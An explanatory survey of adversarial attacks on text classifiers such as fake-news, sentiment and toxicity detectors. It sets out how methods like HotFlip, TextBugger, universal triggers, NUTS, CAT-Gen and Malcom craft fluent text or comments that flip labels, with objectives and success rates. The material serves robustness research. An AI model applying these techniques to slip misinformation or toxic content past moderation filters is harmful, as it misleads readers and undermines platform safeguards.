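# Generating fluent, on-topic adversarial text that changes a classifier's label

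## What an attack on a text classifier must achieve

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, real news or fake. Adversarial text is written or altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. Many attacks of the late 2010s changed single letters or words, which usually left the text looking damaged. From about 2020, researchers began using language models to write whole comments and paraphrases meant to change the label and still read like ordinary prose.

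A program called Malcom wrote one such comment for a news story that *The Guardian* posted on Twitter on 4 June 2018. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) gave the story to a fake-news detector, a neural network that takes an article and its comments as input. The detector correctly labelled the story real. When they added the comment, "he's a conservative from a few months ago", the label changed to fake, although the article was the same. The comment is vague, but it has no spelling mistakes and would not look strange under a political story.

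Some fake news detectors take comments as input because readers' reactions help predict whether a story is false. Only the publisher can change a headline or an article, but anyone with an account can post a comment, and people expect comments to be sloppy. An attacker can therefore use comments to make the detector label a false story as real or a true one as false.

### What the attacker knows

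The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this kind of attack evasion, meaning that the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model instead. The target classifier is the model whose label the attacker wants to change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how each part of the input raises or lowers the output. NIST uses a stricter definition of white-box, in which the attacker must also know the training data and the model's design.

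In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the classifier's parameters, but what the attacker can learn from its output varies widely. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked commercial services that return a confidence score for every label, so they could see whether a change had helped even slightly. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to a true-or-false verdict and at most ten queries (submissions to the target) per text.

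Le and colleagues allowed no queries to the target detectors in their black-box tests. They trained their own stand-in, called a surrogate classifier, wrote comments that changed its label, and then tried those comments on the targets. The surrogate had a large advantage because it shared its training data with the targets. They defend this by arguing that reliably labelled fake news is scarce and mostly public, which is plausible, though a real attacker would probably have only part of the data. A "black-box success rate" therefore means little without knowing what feedback the attacker received.

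The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. An attack may aim for one particular wrong label or for any wrong label. These aims are the same when there are only two labels, as in most fake-news and toxicity detection.

### Edits to letters and words

Edit-based attacks change characters or words in an existing text. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the Soweto township celebrating its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". The topic classifier's label changed from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. HotFlip is a white-box method that estimates how much every possible single-letter swap would increase the classifier's error. It does this with one pass through the network and one calculation of gradients (the rate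 at which the error changes with each part of the input). It then combines swaps using a beam search, which keeps several of the best partly edited versions at each step.

HotFlip allows a swap only if the result is not a known word, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. The rule works as intended, since crowd workers sorted the altered items by topic with a median accuracy of 85.71%, against 87.49% for untouched ones. But it also means that every successful edit leaves a misspelling.

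TextBugger can attack a classifier without access to its parameters. It deletes words one at a time, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, and then alters the words that mattered most. "Foolish" can become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". The four misspellings exploit the fixed dictionary that many classifiers use. These classifiers replace any string outside the dictionary with a generic "unknown" symbol, so the original word no longer contributes to the label. Li and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against Amazon's sentiment service on long film reviews while altering 1.2% of the words.

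A universal trigger is a fixed phrase that changes the label of almost any input it is added to. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews, which cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Finding such a phrase requires white-box access to some model, but anyone can then copy it and use it without that access.

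An input filter, which removes or repairs suspicious text before the classifier receives it, undoes much of this. When Li and colleagues ran a commercial spell-checker over their own adversarial texts, the success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon and from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained a model to recover intended words from garbled ones and placed it in front of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model. A single well-chosen character edit had cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser brought it back to 75%. The words in a trigger may be spelled correctly, but they form no sentence and are unrelated to the review that follows, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026)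 describes triggers as easy to catch with simple heuristics.

Swapping one correctly spelled word for another avoids the spell-checker, which corrected fewer than a tenth of TextBugger's word substitutions, but it can change the meaning. Attackers often look for substitutes among a word's neighbours in an embedding space, which places words that occur in similar contexts close together. Opposites such as "fast" and "slow" also occur in similar contexts (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*), so a substitute can reverse the meaning. Under strict rules against changes of meaning and grammar, Ebrahimi and colleagues could build only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps, 2% of the sentences they tried.

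Later word-swapping attacks did far better. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) report in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit the context, cut one news classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%. They add that such replacements often introduce errors of grammar or meaning. Newer targets have proved much harder to fool. Bethany and colleagues tried four edit-based attacks on misinformation detectors that use large language models to look up and weigh evidence. None got past a modern detector more than 3.90% of the time, while rewriting whole claims worked on 19.95% to 40.34% of them. They acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, because the edit-based attacks need confidence scores that the targets did not provide, so the researchers had to run those attacks against surrogates.

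Le and colleagues compare comments from Malcom and older methods on an article asking why Hollywood no longer casts Renée Zellweger. The older methods alter a human comment taken from another story, "her dad gave her a great smile". TextBugger splits "gave" into "ga ve", and the trigger method puts "edit season edit" in front of the comment. Malcom writes a comment from scratch, "why do we need to ruin this season", which is grammatical and at least sounds like a remark about show business.

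### Adding text and replacing text

Malcom's attack is an added-text attack, which puts new text beside the original input and leaves that input unchanged. A comment cannot change whether the *Guardian* story is true, so if the detector's answer was right before the comment and different afterwards, the detector is now wrong, and nobody has to check the correct label again. The attacker can write anything, provided that the comment stays up long enough for the classifier to process it. Relevance, meaning how well a text fits the article or discussion it belongs to, matters because a moderator or a filter can delete an off-topic comment before then.

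This freedom depends on the label describing something other than the added words. A sentiment label, however, describes the tone of the whole text, and adding enough praise before a hostile review would actually change that tone. To avoid this, Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers, so the search could not return words like "amazing".

A rewriting attack replaces the input with a reworded version, which can change the correct label. If "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", a classifier is correct to switch from positive to negative. Guo and colleagues make the same point with the word "not": inserting it is about the smallest possible edit, but it can reverse a sentence's meaning. A rewriting attack therefore needs evidence of label preservation, meaning that the correct label is the same for the new text as for the original, and this requires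 the rewrite to keep the original's meaning.

It is hard to show that a rewrite has kept the original's correct label, because nobody has labelled the new sentence. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second model to estimate whether the rewrite contradicts the original, and rejects the rewrite if the estimate is too high. One original reports that net sales "decreased" to 49.8 million euros from 59.9 million, which the classifier labels negative. In a rewrite that passed the automatic checks and was listed as a success, net sales "were limited to" 49.8 million from 59.9 million, and the label becomes neutral. The figures still show a fall, but the sentence no longer states one, and a reader might reasonably be unsure which label is correct. Another listed success also passed the checks, although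 it breaks off at "from EUR 59." and so loses most of the earlier figure.

For fact-checking, Bethany and colleagues require a minimum similarity score and a yes-or-no check that the claim's core assertion is unchanged. The check is essential because a false claim reworded until it is true deserves the verdict "true". Asking people is a more direct test. Li and colleagues found that readers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. However, those alterations were mostly small misspellings, which people can easily read past. For edits that replace words or parts of words, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several studies that found the meaning often changes even when the attack includes a constraint meant to preserve it.

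### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

Whole new sentences need a writer, and in these systems the writer is a conditional language model: a model that produces text one token at a time, given some context. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the context might be an article to comment on or a sentence to paraphrase. When such a model writes the adversarial text it is called the generator. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, and appends it to what it has written so far. The probability of a whole comment $c$ of $T$ tokens, given the article $x$, is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

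$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, x)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a comment, the comment's probability is their product, 0.01. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers use the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, x)$, which is small when the model assigns the text a high probability. Dividing it by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, here about 4.6. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step.

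An attack can use the factorisation to generate text by sampling, or to score existing text by its perplexity. Low perplexity is the most common automatic proxy for fluency, which means how closely a text reads like ordinary, correct writing. The proxy is imperfect because a bland or repetitive sentence can also have very low perplexity.

### The objective as a sum

A generator trained only to predict likely text has no reason to change anybody's label. The attacker therefore minimises a sum in which each requirement has its own term:

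$$L(c) = L_{\text{label}}(c) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{fluency}}(c) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{relevance}}(c, x)$$

Each term is a penalty, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much fluency and relevance matter relative to success. In an added-text attack, the last term measures how poorly the text fits the article. In a rewriting attack, $x$ is the original text, and the last term measures how much of its meaning is lost.

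Guo and colleagues give the clearest objective for attacks that rewrite existing text. Their label term is the classifier's score for the correct label, minus the highest score among the wrong labels, plus a fixed margin. The term is zero once a wrong label leads by that margin, so pushing further gains nothing. The fluency term is the text's negative log-likelihood under a language model. For meaning, they use BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with its closest counterpart in the new text, taking context into account, and they penalise any shortfall from a perfect score. Malcom's objective is similar, with two terms for writing like a real commenter, one for staying close to headlines and one for the label, all equally weighted.

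When the requirements are scored as a sum, a large enough gain on the label can outweigh bad prose. When Le and colleagues removed the parts of Malcom that control style and relevance, the generator drifted towards repeating a few words. Other systems treat the requirements as conditions. In the 2024 system of Roth and colleagues, a paraphrase that breaks any constraint gets no reward, however badly it misleads the classifier. This prevents the trade-off, but a text that narrowly misses one threshold gets the same reward as gibberish, which makes it harder for the generator to learn from near misses.

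### Why word choice blocks gradient training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce a penalty, then moves it slightly. An attack on an image classifier can adjust the image in the same way, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Words cannot be adjusted gradually, since the vocabulary has no intermediate steps between "good" and "terrific". When a generator picks one token from its list of probabilities, no gradient passes through that choice, so the classifier's output on the finished comment cannot directly show how to adjust the generator's parameters. There are three common ways around this.

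One is a smooth approximation. The Gumbel-softmax, which both Malcom and Guo and colleagues use, replaces the choice of a single token with a weighted mixture of all of them. If token $j$ has an adjustable score $\theta_j$, its weight in the mixture is

$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + g_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\theta_v + g_v)/\tau)}$$

where $g_j$ is random noise, which imitates the chance element in sampling, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a high temperature the weight spreads over many tokens; as the temperature approaches zero, nearly all of it falls on one, and the mixture comes close to a real choice. The classifier receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, and gradients flow back to the scores. With this method Guo and colleagues cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier to 2.5%. The approximation has a cost, since a mixture of words is not a sentence. At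 the end they have to draw actual tokens, and some of the resulting texts fail to change the label, so they draw repeatedly until one works or a limit is reached. The method also needs the parameters of the target or of a surrogate.

Reinforcement learning needs no gradients from the classifier. The generator writes a complete text and receives a numerical reward based on the classifier's response, for which a confidence score is enough. Training then makes texts with high rewards more probable. But a single number for a whole sentence does not show which words affected it, and learning can be slow and unstable.

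The remaining way is to search by proposing candidates, testing them and keeping the best. TextBugger works like this, and so does HotFlip, which uses gradients only to rank the possible swaps and then makes a real one. Without that ranking, it would have to repeatedly test every character of the alphabet at every position in the text. A black-box attacker who searches needs a query for each test, so a strict query limit rules out trying words one by one. Bethany and colleagues instead use their ten queries to test whole rewrites. One language model proposes a version of the claim, and another uses the outcome to revise the instructions for the next attempt.

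## Two early generators: natural triggers and controlled rewriting

Changing words one at a time can spoil the sentence around them. Two systems from 2020 avoid this by having a model already trained to write sentences choose the words. The attacker adjusts only the model's input, which is a list of random numbers in one system and a product category in the other. Neither system tailors its text to a particular article or discussion.

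### Searching an autoencoder for one phrase

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for universal triggers that read like English. Their method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), generates phrases with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together to copy sentences. The encoder compresses a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a code. The decoder is a conditional language model that reconstructs the sentence from the code.

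An ordinary autoencoder is poor at inventing text, because a code picked at random may be far from the code of any real sentence. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, added two networks to deal with this. One turns random noise into codes. The other, a critic, learns to tell those codes from the codes of real sentences, while the rest of the system learns to make that difficult. Training minimises

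$$-\log p(x \mid \text{enc}(x)) + \lambda\, W(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{noise}})$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the sentence $x$ from its code. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which the critic estimates. It is roughly how far one set of codes would have to move to match the other. Once the two sets overlap, a new noise sample usually decodes into something like a sentence.

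Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already attacked classifiers with such an autoencoder. They started from the code of a given sentence, decoded random points near it, and widened the search until one of the new sentences changed the label. This method needs no gradients, but every decoded sentence requires a query to the classifier. They acknowledge that it also depends on sentences with nearby codes having the same correct label. That assumption is doubtful, because in a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, raters judged only 58% of the sentences that misled the most accurate classifier to be similar to the originals.

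A trigger goes in front of the input and replaces nothing, so NUTS has no original sentence to stay close to. Song and colleagues draw a noise vector $n_0$, turn it into a code, and decode the code into a phrase $t$ of three, five or eight words. They put $t$ in front of many inputs that share the correct label $y$ and measure the classifier's loss $L$, the penalty for wrong answers. A relative of the Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass back through the choice of words, so they can calculate how to change the noise to raise that loss:

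$$n_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left[\, n_k + \eta\, \nabla_{n_k} L(F([t_k; x]), y) \,\right]$$

$F$ is the target classifier, $[t_k; x]$ is an input with the current phrase in front, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ pulls the vector back whenever it moves further than $\epsilon$ from $n_0$. The network that turns noise into codes was trained only on ordinary noise, so a vector that strays too far produces bad text. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the search finds few useful phrases. The paper uses $\epsilon = 10$. The calculation requires white-box access.

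They take 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points and rank the resulting phrases by $m_1 + 0.05\, m_2$, where lower is better. Here $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy with the phrase in place, and $m_2$ is the phrase's average negative log-likelihood per token under GPT-2, a general-purpose language model. One unit of $m_2$ therefore counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

This re-ranking weakens the attack only slightly. For negative film reviews, the classifier's accuracy under attack rises from 7.68% to 8.55%, while the GPT-2 score falls from 8.88 to 6.65, a drop in perplexity from about 7,200 to about 770. Among the candidates for this task, fluency and damage to the classifier were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), so some phrases did well on both.

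### What the phrases did to the classifiers

Song and colleagues tested NUTS on film-review sentiment and on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). For inference, the trigger goes in front of the hypothesis. Both classifiers were small, with 8.7 million and 14.5 million parameters. The table gives their accuracy with eight-word triggers, including the best of 256 phrases drawn at random from the autoencoder.

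| Correct label | No trigger | Best random phrase | NUTS | Ungrammatical triggers (Wallace and colleagues' method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 89.00% | 43.23% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative review | 82.57% | 39.69% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| Entailment | 89.76% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neutral | 86.52% | 8.01% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| Contradiction | 79.83% | 42.79% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

These figures are accuracies, not attack success rates, but the result for negative reviews implies a success rate of at least 89.6%. The gradient search matters for reviews, where random phrases leave accuracy at around 40%. It makes no difference for entailment, since a random phrase already brings accuracy almost to zero.

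The entailment result overstates the attack's success, because a trigger can change the correct label. One of the shorter NUTS triggers for entailment is "a man stabbed his son". A premise about people in a park may entail that somebody is outdoors, but it does not entail a hypothesis that also mentions a stabbing, so the classifier is right to change its answer. Contradiction is a fairer test, because a hypothesis that conflicts with the premise usually still does after an unrelated phrase is added. NUTS was least effective on contradiction of the three inference labels, although the fall from 79.83% to 26.78% is still large.

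Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found the same problem in fact-checking, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of their 18 strongest one-word triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody", which can turn a supported claim into a refuted one. After they added a penalty for changing the claim's meaning, only one of the 18 strongest triggers was a negation.

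The penalty also removed most of the attack's effect on supported claims that the attacker wanted the classifier to call refuted, where the attack had been strongest. The classifier's F1 score on these claims (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.938 without a trigger. The original triggers cut it to 0.060, while the meaning-preserving ones cut it only to 0.702.

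For film reviews, Song and colleagues followed Wallace and colleagues in barring a list of sentiment words. This keeps openly positive or negative words out of the triggers, but it doesn't remove all sentiment, since their eight-word trigger against positive reviews describes an accident and empty windows. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* dropped this restriction and instead kept only phrases that fit common grammatical patterns and had low perplexity under GPT-2. Triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. That phrase is fluent, but a review that opens with it is no longer plainly positive. Even putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews cut accuracy to 38%.

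### Can one phrase suit every input?

A universal trigger must work in front of reviews of any film, so it cannot be tailored to a particular review. The NUTS trigger "combined energy efficiency" reduces the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%. It makes sense as a phrase but has nothing to do with cinema. Song and colleagues measured naturalness, which they define by how likely a person is to notice something abnormal, but did not test relevance separately.

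Crowd workers compared 450 pairs of NUTS and ungrammatical triggers, with five judgements for each pair. When they saw the triggers alone, 77.78% of judgements favoured NUTS and 10.93% favoured the ungrammatical ones. When they saw the triggers with the reviews or hypotheses attached, the preference for NUTS fell to 61.16%. Workers also judged single texts. They called 44.27% of the NUTS texts natural, about twice the 22.84% for texts with ungrammatical triggers but well below the 83.11% for unaltered texts. The workers earned one cent per judgement, so they may not have read carefully.

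The automatic evidence is weaker. Song and colleagues compared word frequencies, GPT-2 scores and the output of two online grammar checkers, but did not set a threshold and count how many triggers a filter would stop. NUTS used more common words than the older method, and its triggers for the inference task scored better under GPT-2 than the original hypotheses did. The grammar results for film reviews look close, with one checker reporting errors in 12.50% of words for NUTS and 15.63% for the ungrammatical triggers. If these figures cover the 32 words of the six triggers listed for each method, the counts are four errors and five.

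A fixed phrase has another weakness: a defender who has found it once can block it everywhere. Defenders can also plant bait. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) trained classifiers to link chosen words, such as "queen gambit", strongly to one label. An attacker who follows the gradient tends to arrive at those words or similar ones, which a second network then recognises. This caught up to 99% of the ungrammatical triggers, with false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary texts in most cases. NUTS also follows the gradient, so it might be caught the same way, but only if its decoder can fit the bait into a plausible phrase.

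Atanasova and colleagues made the text more relevant by keeping only a single word universal and generating the rest for each input. They gave GPT-2 a piece of evidence and five trigger words, and it wrote a claim about the evidence using at least one of those words. With meaning-preserving triggers, the fact-checker's F1 score fell from 0.866 on ordinary claims to 0.635 on the generated ones. The claims matched their subjects but often not their intended labels, with an F1 score of only 0.607 between intended and actual labels. Some also made little sense, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region," which was built around the trigger "against" and meant to be false.

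### Changing the product under review

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), short for Controlled Adversarial Text Generation, rewrites each input separately. The correct label has to stay the same, so the method is designed to change only an attribute that should not affect it, such as the product being reviewed. If a happy customer's review of a knife becomes a review of a phone case, it should still be positive. A classifier that now labels it negative has apparently relied on words about the product.

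The system has an encoder and a decoder, as NUTS does, plus a small network that turns a product category into a list of 256 numbers, $c$. In the first stage of training, the decoder learns to reproduce a review $s$ from its code $z$ and its category, by minimising the review's negative log-likelihood. Meanwhile an attribute classifier learns to recognise the category of a review. In the second stage, Wang and colleagues replace $c$ with the numbers for a different category, $c'$, and train the decoder to minimise

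$$-\log q_A(c' \mid D_\tau(c', z))$$

averaged over reviews and categories. $D_\tau$ is the decoder's output, softened by the Gumbel-softmax at temperature $\tau$, and $q_A$ is the probability that the attribute classifier gives to the new category. The attribute classifier itself stays fixed. Neither objective mentions sentiment, so only the earlier practice at copying encourages the decoder to keep the reviewer's opinion.

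The target classifier comes in at the last stage. For each review, Wang and colleagues generate a version for every other category $a'$ and keep the one for which the target gives the original label $y$ the lowest probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a} \left[ -\log p(y \mid s_{a'}) \right]$$

The experiments used Amazon reviews of at most 25 tokens from ten categories, so each review has nine possible rewrites, one for each other category. Choosing among them takes nine queries to the target classifier and requires its confidence scores, but not its gradients. Accuracy fell as more categories were allowed, as one would expect with more attempts.

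The CAT-Gen paper measures diversity with BLEU-4, which counts the runs of up to four words that a text shares with a reference, here the original review. CAT-Gen scored 38.8, against 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for NL-adv, two attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. A low score means only that the rewrite differs from the original, and the differences could include changes in meaning, which the attack has to avoid.

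Wang and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity under three language models, where lower is more fluent. On the first, CAT-Gen scored 729.5, against 964.3 for NL-adv and 1,853.7 for TextFooler, and it also did best on the second. On the third, which was trained on news text, TextFooler was slightly ahead, at 336.7 to CAT-Gen's 358.9. CAT-Gen was therefore usually more fluent than word substitution by this measure, but its output was not always good prose, and one of the rewrites shown in the paper begins "good fabric, no thin".

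### Does the sentiment survive?

That rewrite comes from a positive review that praised a mystery's story as "not as predictable as some". In the clothing version, the phrase becomes "not as predictable as pictured", and the classifier's label changes to negative. Wang and colleagues count this as an error by the classifier, but a shopper who reads that a garment is less predictable than its picture would probably take it as a complaint.

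The other two displayed examples have similar problems. One rewrite turns a negative book review into a kitchen review and changes "lacking in good directions" to "covered in good directions", and the classifier now labels it positive. In the knife review, "only switched because" becomes "only problem because", which introduces a problem the customer never mentioned. All three rewrites changed some of the evaluation along with the product, although a reader might still give the last one its original label.

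Better generators would remove some of these slips, but the assumption behind the method is also unreliable because a word's sentiment can depend on the product. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives nearly the same example, in which "unpredictable" is positive for a film script and negative for a car's steering. According to *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings* (2018), "mysterious" is praise in book reviews, but in electronics reviews it typically describes a product that breaks down without warning. Wang and colleagues balanced positive and negative reviews when they trained the attribute classifier. This stops it from treating a bad review as a sign of a particular category, but the same word can still mean different things in reviews of a novel and a shirt.

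A more careful rewriter would change fewer words. *DoCoGen* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) also moves reviews between product categories, but to create extra training data. It first masks the words that are typical of the old category but not of the new one, and a language model then fills only those gaps. For example, when a complaint about a knife becomes one about an iPod, "Quality Control was poor" stays unchanged. But a word common to both categories would not be masked, and its sentiment could still reverse in the new category.

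Doubt about the labels also affects CAT-Gen's most striking result. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 rewrites that had misled the target and tested a retrained copy of it on them. The copy labelled only 49.3% correctly, compared with 84.7% for TextFooler's texts and 82.9% for NL-adv's. A classifier with a different design did little better on the rewrites, at 51.5%. Wang and colleagues argue from these results that CAT-Gen's attacks are "more natural and meaningful". But if a rewrite has turned praise into complaint, a classifier that labels it correctly will be marked wrong, so changed labels would produce the same pattern.

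Finally, they added CAT-Gen rewrites to the training data under the original labels. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 92.5% on other rewrites that had misled the original classifier, and from 91.9% to 92.4% on ordinary reviews. Accuracy on word-substitution attacks barely changed, falling from 84.7% to 84.4% on TextFooler's texts and rising from 82.9% to 83.4% on NL-adv's. The large gain may reflect real robustness to a change of product. However, every rewrite in the test had misled the original classifier, so a model could also score well by recognising CAT-Gen's odd style and reversing its usual answer. Including rewrites that the original classifier had labelled correctly would help to distinguish these explanations.

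## How Malcom learns to write misleading comments

Unlike NUTS and CAT-Gen, Malcom takes an article as input and writes a comment for it. Le and colleagues train its generator once, on thousands of articles and their comments. They train it to write comments that sound like a real user's, suit the subject and push a fake-news detector towards the label the attacker wants. After training, the generator needs no further gradient calculations or queries to comment on a new article, whereas TextBugger and HotFlip have to start a new search for every text.

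### Learning from real comments

The generator receives an article and a list of random numbers $z$. Changing $z$ gives a different comment on the same article. In the first stage of training, the generator learns to predict real comments from the articles people posted them under, by minimising the comments' negative log-likelihood. This loss is called $L_{\text{MLE}}$, after maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to train a language model. The comments are between 5 and 20 words long.

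In the sample training log that Le and colleagues published with their code, the loss in this stage falls from 7.89 after the first pass through the data to 3.10 fifty passes later. If the loss is averaged per token, as is usual, the perplexity falls from about 2,660 to 22.

During this stage, the generator always predicts the next word of a comment that a person wrote. When it generates a comment, it has to continue from its own words, and one odd word can lead to another. The second stage therefore trains it on whole comments that it generated, and adds three penalties, for style, relevance and the detector's label.

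### A discriminator for style

The style penalty comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its discriminator learns to tell real comments from generated ones, as the critic in NUTS does with codes, while the generator learns to write comments that are hard to tell from real ones.

Malcom uses a relativistic version, which compares a real comment $c$ with a generated one $c^*$ instead of judging each alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, gives the standard losses for the discriminator and the generator:

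$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(c) - D(c^*)\big)\right]$$

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(c^*) - D(c)\big)\right]$$

$D$ is the discriminator's score, which is high for text that looks real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pairs. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the real comment scores 2 and the generated one scores −1. The discriminator then gives a probability of 0.95 that the real comment is the more realistic one, so its loss is 0.05 and the generator's is 3.05. If the generator improves until its comment also scores 2, both losses are 0.69.

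In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns only to raise the scores of its own output. The discriminator can end up rating everything as real, even though half of what it receives is generated. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the discriminator should assign real data a lower probability of being real as the generated data improves, and the subtraction makes this happen.

In both losses, Le and colleagues subtract the scores in the reverse of the usual order. If a high score meant "realistic", the generator would learn to write worse comments and the discriminator would learn to score them higher. But the formulas work if a high score means "artificial", because reversing the sign of $D$ turns them into the standard losses. File names in their released code also contain "rsgan", short for relativistic standard GAN, so the unusual signs probably reflect a difference in notation, not method.

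Both networks are based on RelGAN, an earlier text generator. RelGAN's relational memory uses self-attention, which helps it keep track of words further back in the text, according to *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022).

It is unclear how much a GAN improves the writing. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared several text GANs with a model trained only by maximum likelihood. The maximum-likelihood model produced better samples than the GANs once its temperature was lowered, which makes a model choose likely words more often. But Malcom's discriminator is also meant to keep the attack from ruining the prose, and Le and colleagues did not test whether a simpler likelihood penalty would do this equally well.

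### Matching comments to titles

A comment can sound human and have nothing to do with the story. Malcom's relevance penalty compares generated comments with article titles using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two collections are. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) traces it to work by Gretton and colleagues in 2012, who used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Its square is

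$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h, h')] + \mathbb{E}[k(c, c')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h, c)]$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ represent two titles, and $c$ and $c'$ represent two generated comments, each as a list of numbers. The kernel $k$ scores how similar two items are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a, b) = \exp(-\lVert a - b \rVert^2 / 2)$, which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first two terms measure similarity within each collection, and the last measures similarity between them. The result is zero when the two collections have the same distribution.

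However, this does not match each comment to its own article. In the definition from *A Kernel Approach to Multivariate Generalized Gammas Convolutions* (2026), the items from the two collections are drawn independently, so the last term compares any title with any comment.

Suppose, for example, that a single number represents each text, with one title about a police operation at 0 and one about a film star at 3. If the generator writes one comment at 0 and one at 3, the MMD is zero. It is still zero if the two comments are swapped, so that each appears under the wrong story. If both comments are about the police, averaging over all pairs gives a squared MMD of about 0.49. The penalty therefore discourages the generator from writing about the same subject everywhere, but not from putting comments under the wrong stories.

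The link between a comment and its own article has to come from two other steps. In the first training stage, the generator trains on each real comment together with its article. After training, Le and colleagues generate several comments for each article from different values of $z$ and keep the one whose topics are closest to the title's.

Le and colleagues measure topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which models a text as a mixture of topics. An article might be 70% politics, 20% crime and 10% celebrity news. A comment with proportions of 60%, 30% and 10% has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to it, while one with 10%, 10% and 80% has a similarity of 0.28. Their printed formula for relevance is one minus the cosine similarity, but they treat higher scores as more relevant. Presumably they used the similarity itself, or "cos" in their formula means a distance.

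Malcom's reported relevance is higher than it would be on an independent measure, because Le and colleagues select comments by LDA similarity to the title and then score them by LDA similarity to the article. One of their two datasets has no article texts, so there they use the title for both steps.

### Passing the detector's answer back to the generator

The last penalty is the attack itself. Let $f$ be the detector's predicted probability that an article is fake, given the article, its existing comments and the new comment. The target label $L^*$ is 0 for "real" and 1 for "fake". The generator minimises

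$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\left[L^* \log f + (1 - L^*) \log(1 - f)\right]$$

When the attacker wants the label "real", the loss reduces to $-\log(1 - f)$. If a comment lowers the predicted probability of "fake" from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss falls from $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$ to $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$.

The label changed at 0.5, but the loss is still above zero at 0.3, so training continues to move the score further past the threshold. In contrast, the objective used by Guo and colleagues stops pushing once the wrong label leads by a fixed margin. Going further may be useful in a black-box attack, because a comment that barely changes the surrogate's label might not change another detector's.

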